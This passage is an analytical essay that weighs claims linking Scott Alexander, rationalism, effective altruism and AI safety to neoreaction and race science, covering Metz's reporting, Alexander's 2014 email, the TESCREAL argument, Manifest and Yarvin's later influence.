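Alexander's strongest complaint about the article's account of his views concerned Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*. Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself" with Murray in one post, and described Murray as having proposed a link between race and IQ. He added in the next sentence that Alexander had elsewhere noted Murray's belief that Black people are genetically less intelligent than white people. Most readers would conclude that Alexander shared that belief. But the post in which Alexander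 agreed with Murray was about poverty. Both men doubted that a 55-year-old trucker from Kentucky could be taught to code, and favoured a guaranteed basic income.

Alexander was right that the two sentences, set side by side, misled readers. He was less convincing when he called Murray's position in that post unrelated to the controversy. He had written there that neither he nor Murray would "reduce all class differences to heredity", which allows heredity some role in class, if not in race. He also didn't say in his statement what he thought about race and IQ. In 2017 he had called "hereditarian left" about as good a label for himself as he was likely to find, but the article that proposed the label confined its scientific claim to differences between individuals of similar ancestry.

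Alexander also answered the suggestion that he was close to the right-wing figures in the article. He said he had met Thiel once and exchanged about two sentences with him, and that he had written a 30,000-word condemnation of another, presumably a reference to Yarvin and the Anti-Reactionary FAQ. The condemnation is good evidence that he rejected neoreaction as a political programme. It is weaker evidence about his views on human biodiversity, because a person can reject monarchy and still accept what neoreactionaries say about race.

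Alexander's defenders made a weaker case about Nick Land. Aaronson and Reason both excused the link to Land's blog by saying that he was then known for writing about AI and had not yet turned to neoreaction. But Land had published his essay "The Dark Enlightenment" in 2012, before Slate Star Codex opened in 2013. Alexander would have known about Land's neoreactionary writing when he linked to the blog, though the link doesn't mean he endorsed it.

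Aaronson's better objection was that rationalism can also lead people away from extremism. He argued that someone who finds respectable sources confidently wrong about one thing may go on to accept a whole conspiracy theory, whereas a rationalist learns to judge each question separately and not to adopt anyone's entire worldview. He added that Alexander had talked some readers out of voting for Trump precisely because he gave right-wing views a fair hearing. Aaronson said that he had told Metz all this and that none of it appeared in the article.

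The article was certainly worse for leaving it out. But Aaronson offered no more evidence that the blog led readers out of neoreaction than Metz did that it led them in, and both could be true. A blog could, for example, lead ten readers in and thirty out. Aaronson even accepted a mild form of Metz's thesis, that some people who learn to think for themselves will think bad things, but he judged the benefit worth the risk.

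In *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists* (2021), the economics writer Noah Smith estimated an upper limit on the share of Bay Area tech workers who read Slate Star Codex. He started from the area's roughly 387,000 tech workers and the about 8,000 people who answered the blog's 2020 reader survey. Even if the true readership was four times that, and every reader was a Bay Area tech worker, readers would make up 8.3% of those workers. Only about 40% of the respondents worked in computing, which lowers the limit to about 3.3%, and many of them must have lived outside the Bay Area.

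Smith then looked at the industry's politics. In a 2014 analysis of political donors, online computer services ranked as the third most liberal industry, behind academia and entertainment and ahead of newspapers. In 2020 the internet industry gave 92% of its donations to Democrats. Surveys of tech founders found them warier of regulation and unions than most Democrats, but less authoritarian and lower in racial resentment.

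This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the tech industry as a whole is on the far right, but a weaker one to Metz, who was mainly worried about a few powerful readers. Smith conceded that Altman and Graham were fans, and said only that he would want much more evidence that the blog influenced such people. Newcomer, who defended the article, thought its real subject was what men like Thiel and Andreessen believed about democracy. He argued that the industry's ordinary Democrats would rather not find out, because they did business with these men. If so, neither a survey of ordinary Democrats nor a close reading of Slate Star Codex can settle what men like Thiel and Andreessen believed.

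### The email of February 2014

The best evidence against Alexander came out after the Times article. Topher Brennan, an internet acquaintance who had criticised the rationalists' dealings with neoreactionaries, posted screenshots of an email Alexander had sent him on 20 February 2014, three months after Finley's article. *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* (2024), a long, critical post on the blog Miniver, reprints the email and Brennan's reasons for posting it. Brennan said Alexander was accusing Metz of dishonesty while being dishonest about his own history with the far right.

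In the email, Alexander argued that he wasn't wasting his time with neoreactionaries. His first point was that human biodiversity is "probably partially correct or at least very non-provably not-correct". He asked Brennan never to tell anyone he had said so, and threatened, perhaps jokingly, to leave the internet or take "some sort of horrible revenge". He called the neoreactionaries' output "a vast stream of garbage with occasional nuggets of absolute gold", and was confident he could tune out the garbage.

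He also gave three reasons for criticising them in public. Posts about neoreaction brought in about five times his usual traffic. He hoped to improve the movement by getting it to drop its talk of monarchy, feudalism, the Cathedral and traditional gender roles. He also wanted to spread "the good parts of Reactionary thought". He wrote that becoming a reactionary would be stupid and would make it harder to reach people who weren't reactionaries.

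He thought his FAQ might have inspired some of the recent press interest in the movement. He may well have been right, since Finley had drawn on it soon after it appeared. A rationalist's attempt to refute neoreaction therefore probably brought it some of its early publicity.

*The Scott Alexander Email*, an edition annotated by segyges, follows up the links Alexander gave. His first source for human biodiversity was a post arguing that the gap in test scores between Black and white Americans is probably in large part genetic. The second was a post by the blogger Steve Sailer about a survey of intelligence researchers that included a question on the same gap. Alexander's sentence on human biodiversity is hard to read as being about anything else. segyges also points out that Alexander told Brennan it was very important that crime had risen tenfold in a century, although he had argued in his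 own FAQ that the rise was probably due to more crimes being reported.

segyges concluded that Alexander attacks the views he secretly holds in order to advertise them. That goes too far for most of neoreaction, since Alexander wanted its followers to give up monarchy, which is rather a lot to give up. For human biodiversity it is closer to the truth. He thought the idea was probably partly right, hid this, and hoped to pass on the parts of neoreaction he found valuable. This supports the gateway claim better than the passages of Metz's article that his critics fought over, because it shows an intention to move readers. It doesn't show that any of them moved.

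Newcomer asked Alexander whether he disputed that the email was real. Alexander replied that he didn't want more pieces written about him and "would prefer not to contribute to them". When Newcomer asked whether he had said anything about it elsewhere, he answered "No." Brennan, who had since deleted the screenshots, told Newcomer they were "100% real". The writer Kiera Havens, quoted in the Miniver post, says Alexander published a categorical denial on another of his websites. Her account is hard to reconcile with his answer to Newcomer, unless he posted the denial afterwards.

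Elizabeth Sandifer, who wrote *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, made a broader case against Alexander in her essay "The Beigeness". She argued that his long posts make readers feel they are thinking seriously but say very little. In her view, the weak arguments are spread so thinly that it is hard to find a clearly damning passage, "which is of course the point". Elsewhere she called his readership "extremely fertile grounds for white nationalist recruitment", the strongest form of the gateway claim. She allowed, though, that Alexander might sincerely be a wide-eyed speculator.

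The email partly supports Sandifer. Readers of the blog could not tell what Alexander thought about race and intelligence, and Metz had made the same observation about his roundabout style. But Sandifer also treats the length of the posts as a deliberate way to hide his views, and there is a more ordinary explanation. Alexander has said that he writes a post in a couple of hours, more or less as he would talk, and people who write that way tend to write at length.

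The Miniver post agrees with Sandifer that nobody should trust Alexander, but takes his liberalism to be sincere. On this reading, his mistake was thinking he could sift through racist material without any of it affecting his judgment. This explanation fits the email better than a secret conversion does, and it also accounts for the FAQ.

### Metz's defence

When Newcomer asked about the criticism in 2021, Metz advised people to read the story, or to read it again if they already had. He said more on 16 March 2024 to Zack M. Davis, the LessWrong user who had disputed Breitbart's account of neoreaction's origins. Davis published an edited transcript as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex* (2024).

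Davis called the Murray passage a "pretty sleazy guilt-by-association attempt". Metz agreed that a writer can quote somebody on one subject without sharing their other views. But he said "it's also true that what I wrote was true," and that Alexander and his community often discussed race and IQ, directly or indirectly. He said he had done a great deal of reporting that did not necessarily appear in the story. He also found it ironic that people who believed in discussing anything thought he should not have raised the subject.

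The irony is real, but it doesn't answer Davis's objection, which was to the evidence rather than the topic. If Metz had better evidence of what Alexander believed, he needed to show it to his readers, but he showed them a post about poverty instead. Neither man mentions the 2014 email in the transcript, though it would have been far stronger evidence for Metz.

LessWrong users disagreed about this in the comments on the interview. One sided with Metz, arguing that Alexander did hold the view the passage implied, even if the link didn't prove it. Another replied that giving fake evidence for something you believe is not a minor wrong. A third thought Alexander's statement was no better, since he had made the accusation look baseless without denying it.

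Metz defended printing the surname by arguing that Alexander was influential, and said that OpenAI had mentioned Slate Star Codex in its response to a lawsuit by Elon Musk. He had found the name in less than five minutes. He said a newspaper should withhold such a fact only for a very good reason, such as real danger to the person.

Davis also challenged the paragraph about Kelsey Piper, which he thought poorly paraphrased what she must have meant. Metz replied that he had checked everything with her before publication and that she had objected only afterwards. Neither of them mentioned whether Metz had looked at the reader survey.

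## Claims since 2021 that AI safety and effective altruism lean to the far right

Metz had written about one blog and its readers. By 2023 other critics were making a similar case against the whole field of AI safety and against effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good and funds much of the work on AI risk. Both had become better known by then. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist, had committed an enormous fraud, and people who feared AI had begun calling for a halt to it. Most of the new critics started from the history of eugenics rather than from Yarvin, but they wrote about some of the same people.

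### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the word TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four hope, in slightly different ways, that technology will take people beyond human limits, into space or past the arrival of superhuman machines. Longtermists think the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important things in ethics. Torres, a former longtermist, admitted in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the term was clunky, but thought that little of what was happening in AI made sense without it. Torres applied it to the companies building AI and to Yudkowsky, who wanted them to stop.

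Gebru and Torres made the full argument in a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. They wanted to explain why artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do whatever a human mind can, had become such a dominant goal. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, they trace the values behind that goal to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

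*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, repeats the argument and fills in some steps. According to the paper, the TESCREAL movements adopted early eugenicists' ideas about IQ, and most of their supporters dream of a machine more intelligent than any human. Like some religions, the movements offer a choice between utopia and apocalypse. Fear of the apocalypse makes supporters want to build the machine first rather than hold back.

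That last step fits some people well. Metz had already reported that two founders of DeepMind shared the rationalists' fears. But the step doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who wants AI research paused indefinitely. The historical step is harder to use against AI safety, because whether a machine much cleverer than people would be dangerous doesn't depend on what the first people to worry about it thought of IQ tests. The history is more relevant to Gebru and Torres's own question of why people want AGI so badly. But someone would still have to show that the people building it now hold the old attitudes, and tracing their intellectual ancestry doesn't show that.

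In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan (not the Topher Brennan who posted Alexander's email) granted that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky thinks AI will probably kill everyone and Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cost lives, but both assume that human minds aren't special, that the future will get strange soon and that AI will largely decide how it goes. A medieval peasant would notice these shared assumptions, just as they would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. Ozy Brennan objected that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

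Torres answers that effective altruists and those who want AI as fast as possible have "more or less identical" visions of the future. That may be true, but the first group wants to slow the technology down and the second wants to speed it up, so a label that covers both is a poor guide to what either will do. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, as Ozy Brennan pointed out, and so agrees with Yudkowsky on the policy Yudkowsky cares about most. However, Brennan spent much more of the essay on longtermist ethics than on eugenics, which leaves the central historical claim largely unanswered.

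Neoreaction is not one of the seven TESCREAL movements, and DAIR's summary mentions neither Yarvin nor Finley. Gebru and Torres's claim about shared ideas therefore doesn't depend on monarchism. Others have since connected the TESCREAL argument to neoreaction. *Technofascism* (2026), a blog post that cites the TESCREAL paper, opens with Peter Thiel at the 2016 Republican convention and his financial support for Yarvin.

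### The Manifest conference

In June 2024 the Guardian reporters Jason Wilson and Ali Winston wrote about Manifest, a conference on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. It was held at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue run by Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that also runs LessWrong. Wilson and Winston reported that Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, had helped pay for the venue, and that racists and eugenicists had spoken there. In a passage quoted in Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024), they described effective altruism and rationalism as part of the "Tescreal" movements, which they said had influence with Altman, Andreessen and Elon Musk. They borrowed the term from Gebru and Torres, and nothing in the passage comes from Finley.

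Quillette's writer, who had attended the conference and enjoyed it, found many mistakes. The reporters had called Manifund a prediction market, but it is a grant programme. Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, said that no FTX money had gone into buying the venue, that the reporters had misidentified the owner of the company holding it, and that he had never received their request for comment. The reporters had taken the claim about FTX money from a lawsuit. Quillette also objected that Altman and Andreessen did not seem to have listened to Yudkowsky, since Altman was building superintelligence and Andreessen was paying people to argue for building it faster.

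These errors don't affect what the Guardian reported about the speakers. Richard Hanania had written white-nationalist commentary under a pen name in the early 2010s, for which he has apologised. Jonathan Anomaly wrote a paper called "Defending Eugenics". Quillette argued that Anomaly uses the word to mean things like screening embryos, but that readers would take it to mean forced sterilisation. The distinction matters, but Anomaly chose the title himself, so it is hard to blame the Guardian for using the word.

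A pseudonymous attendee wrote in *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* (2024) that they had liked most of the people there and thought the Guardian's article was flawed, but still agreed with its main point. The attendee would class eight of the special guests at Manifest and LessOnline, a related event, under eugenics or human biodiversity. Austin Chen (2024), in *Why so many racists at Manifest*, counted 57 featured speakers at Manifest, so the eight made up at most about one in seven of them.

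Chen, who had invited most of the guests, asked people to be angry with him and not with his co-organisers. He thought it mattered more that speakers had something to add than that they had a past free of scandal, and he said that a prediction market needs people who disagree. Before the conference, the organisers had worried about inviting too many controversial people, and Chen had looked for "warm, kind and gracious" guests to balance them. A professional forecaster replied in the comments that he had stayed away because of such speakers and did not want to help balance them out. The forecaster apologised for drawing a wrong conclusion about one of Hanania's essays, but did not change his mind about the conference.

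The Guardian's evidence of a shared venue is stronger than Finley's, because speakers have to be invited, whereas anybody could open a LessWrong account in 2013. But sharing a venue with AI safety researchers doesn't mean the speakers shared their ideas about AI. Brian Chau, one of the guests the Guardian objected to, was there to argue against pausing AI. In the discussion *Guardian article covering Lightcone Infrastructure*, someone from Lightcone's side said that LessOnline had chosen its guests differently, and that racism in a blogger's work would have been a reason to drop them. Another user asked the forum for some introspection, then gave up and advised people of colour to run.

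The attendee's post also connects Manifest to neoreaction. Yarvin wasn't there, but his personal assistant was, and Yarvin held an afterparty at his house for people who had attended. According to the attendee, the party drew nearly everyone from the events who was "vaguely racist", along with many others who were probably just curious, and some guests plainly idolised Yarvin. The attendee also wrote that a small group on the old LessWrong, obsessed with race and IQ, "arguably gave rise to the modern alt-right". Breitbart had made a similar claim about the origins of neoreaction, and the attendee offered no more evidence than Breitbart had.

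### Thorstad on race science

The philosopher David Thorstad has continued to count such invitations to Manifest. At Manifest 2023, after protests, the organisers changed Hanania's invitation from a talk to a book signing. He returned as a special guest in 2024 and spoke in 2025. The physicist Steve Hsu spoke in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the geneticist and blogger Razib Khan in 2024 and 2026. Cremieux, a pseudonymous writer, spoke in 2025 and 2026. After the row in 2024 the organisers knew what people objected to, so the later invitations were deliberate, even if an earlier guest list could have been careless.

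Much of Thorstad's blog, Reflective Altruism, is philosophical criticism of effective altruism. In a series outlined in *Blog update*, he treats human biodiversity as the latest form of race science and examines how it has affected effective altruism and surrounding communities. After an introduction, he devotes one part each to Manifest, Hanania and Alexander. He also argues that debating race science is itself harmful. Chen would disagree, since he hoped that meeting opponents in person would make people less hostile to one another.

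LessWrong users had mixed reactions to the part on Alexander in *Human Biodiversity Part 4 Astral Codex Ten*. One found it "not very convincing" and another thought it relied mostly on social association. A third called it biased but relatively well sourced, and worth reading for anyone wanting to understand the case against human biodiversity. The complaint about association has some force where the evidence is a list of conference guests, but much less where it is a person's own writing, such as Alexander's 2014 email.

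Thorstad's four parts are about human biodiversity rather than neoreaction. Finley had treated human biodiversity as one of the ideas underpinning neoreaction. Thorstad's approach seems better, because in LessWrong's 2014 survey far more people thought well of human biodiversity than called themselves neoreactionaries. A critic who looks only for neoreactionaries will miss most of the people Thorstad is worried about. But his evidence concerns particular writers and events, and it can't show that such ideas drew people to AI safety or that they affect the work people do there.

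### The profiles of Yarvin in 2025

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, journalists wrote about Yarvin again and renewed the older association between him and rationalists. Ava Kofman, who profiled him for the New Yorker that June, credited Finley's TechCrunch article with revealing that Yarvin was Mencius Moldbug, and placed self-described rationalists among the movement's early readers. Her credit shows that Finley's article was still influential nearly twelve years later, though for identifying Yarvin rather than for its sentence about LessWrong.

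Saying that Finley "revealed" even Yarvin's name may be too strong. Yarvin had given the talk Pein later cited to an audience in 2012, so he wasn't hiding his identity very carefully. Finley probably made the name easy to find for people who had never read the blog.

The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin's Cranky Yearnings* says that Yarvin started out as a "prolific commenter" on Overcoming Bias, which it describes as "later" LessWrong. But Overcoming Bias continued under Robin Hanson after Yudkowsky moved his own writing to LessWrong, a new site. It is also doubtful that Yarvin started out as a commenter there, because he already had his own blog when he began commenting. These are small slips, but together they make it sound as though Yarvin came out of LessWrong.

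The Bulwark's writer also calls Yarvin "a rationalist", apparently meaning that he believes in the scientific method. Anyone who has just read about self-described rationalists obsessed with AI will probably take him for one of them, though Yarvin thought their project ridiculous. The writer traces Yarvin's ideas to libertarians such as Murray Rothbard and Hans-Hermann Hoppe, the Victorian essayist Thomas Carlyle, and James Burnham, a former Marxist who became an editor of National Review, none of whom had any connection to LessWrong.

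### Finley's forecast

Finley predicted in 2013 that neoreaction in its pure form would "probably never catch on" beyond its tiny following. For about ten years he looked right. In *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, published on his newsletter Astral Codex Ten a decade after his rebuttal of the movement, Scott Alexander called it "stillborn", a few hundred people pretending to be monarchists on the internet. Neoreactionaries had wanted competent elites to rule over the foolish masses. Then Trump won by setting the masses against the elites, and the alt-right replaced neoreaction as the exciting form of conservatism for young people. Alexander thought better movements had taken up the neoreactionaries' few interesting ideas. People who wanted cheaper housing, for instance, could now join a movement that campaigned for it without supporting monarchy.

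Alexander traced effective accelerationism, whose supporters want AI developed as quickly and freely as possible, partly to Nick Land. In his account, they had dropped Land's views on race and said little about his enthusiasm for robots killing everybody. If Alexander is right, the neoreactionary ideas that survive in arguments about AI are held by opponents of AI safety. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but this is consistent with Land's own writing about wanting superhuman intelligence sooner.

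Alexander also argued that the press had taken an interest because many people hate the tech industry and the easiest way to attack something is to call it right-wing. Tech employees favour Democrats ten to one, which made that difficult, so he thought journalists had written about Thiel until readers tired of him and then turned to Yarvin. This theory fits Pein fairly well but fits Finley poorly, since Finley was writing for a site about start-ups and played down the movement's numbers in tech. It also leaves out the part that Alexander's own FAQ may have played.

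In 2025, Alexander argued in *Moldbug Sold Out* that Yarvin had got close to power by giving up what he once believed. Yarvin had originally thought that a dictator who rose through popular politics would be a disaster, much like Hitler. The ruler he proposed instead would come to power without seeking it and would compete for residents with the rulers of many other small states. A board of directors could dismiss him. To stop a dismissed ruler from calling in the army, Yarvin proposed weapons that would fire only with a cryptographic key, with the directors holding a key that overrode the ruler's. Alexander collected sixteen such conditions from Yarvin's old posts and found that the Trump administration met none of them.

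He allowed that Yarvin might have changed his mind, or might be supporting whoever happened to be in power, as reactionaries are supposed to do. He wrote that in 2013 he had hoped neoreactionaries would keep the good parts of Yarvin's thought and drop the rest. He had told Topher Brennan much the same in 2014. In the later post, he doesn't say whether he counted human biodiversity among the good parts.

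Yarvin has readers that Finley did not expect. His two newsletters together had nearly 61,000 subscribers when The Bulwark published its article, though many people may subscribe to both. Vice-President JD Vance has cited him approvingly. A senior adviser at DOGE, the office that Musk led to cut the federal government, told the Washington Post it was an "open secret" that everyone in policymaking roles had read Yarvin, who had been proposing since 2008 to retire all government employees.

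Max Read, in his newsletter Read Max, compared Yarvin to a baseball prospect who attracts years of excited coverage and never makes the team. He argued that conservatives had been complaining about bureaucracy and liberal universities for forty years, so DOGE could have come from Yarvin or from many duller people. Read suspected that journalists had the influence backwards, and that Thiel wants power anyway and Yarvin supplies an intellectual excuse. He thought that if Yarvin matters, it is because junior staff take him seriously. Yarvin also played down his influence. He told the New York Times that his relationship with Vance was "definitely overstated" and, as an example of his contact with powerful people, said he had sent Andreessen an article about Franklin Roosevelt.

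Kofman made a stronger claim in the notes to The New Yorker's *The Man Who Thinks Trump Should Be King* (2025), a podcast about her profile, writing that Yarvin's influence on the right "maybe can't be overstated". But she conceded much of Read's point by adding that Yarvin gets many of his ideas from talking to powerful people in Silicon Valley and Washington. The Bulwark's writer took a middle position, doubting that Yarvin had any specific influence on policy but arguing that he gave investors permission to support Trump.

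The adviser's remark is the best evidence because it comes from inside, though it is one person's account, and reading a writer doesn't mean doing what he says. Finley's forecast about neoreaction in its pure form has held up. Nobody in power has proposed a joint-stock monarchy, and Yarvin, neoreaction's founder, gave the administration a C-minus in March 2025. But Finley underestimated how much influence Yarvin could gain without the pure form being adopted. Finley's vaguer remark that a certain set of ideas was spreading among start-ups has held up better than the forecast.

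### AI safety under Trump

The Trump administration fell out badly with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and presents itself as especially concerned with safety. One would expect the administration to get on with such companies if AI safety belonged to the same right. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

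This counts against the idea that AI safety and the Trump administration are political allies. It is weaker evidence against Gebru and Torres, whose argument is about eugenics and who could reply that two heirs of the same tradition may disagree over who controls a weapon. The tech figures around Trump also disagree about AI. Andreessen is the main patron of effective accelerationism, while Musk, who ran DOGE, is more sympathetic to the rationalists' fears than Andreessen or Altman, according to Quillette, though he also builds advanced AI. Thiel's funding of both MIRI and Yarvin's company was never good evidence that the two had the same goals.
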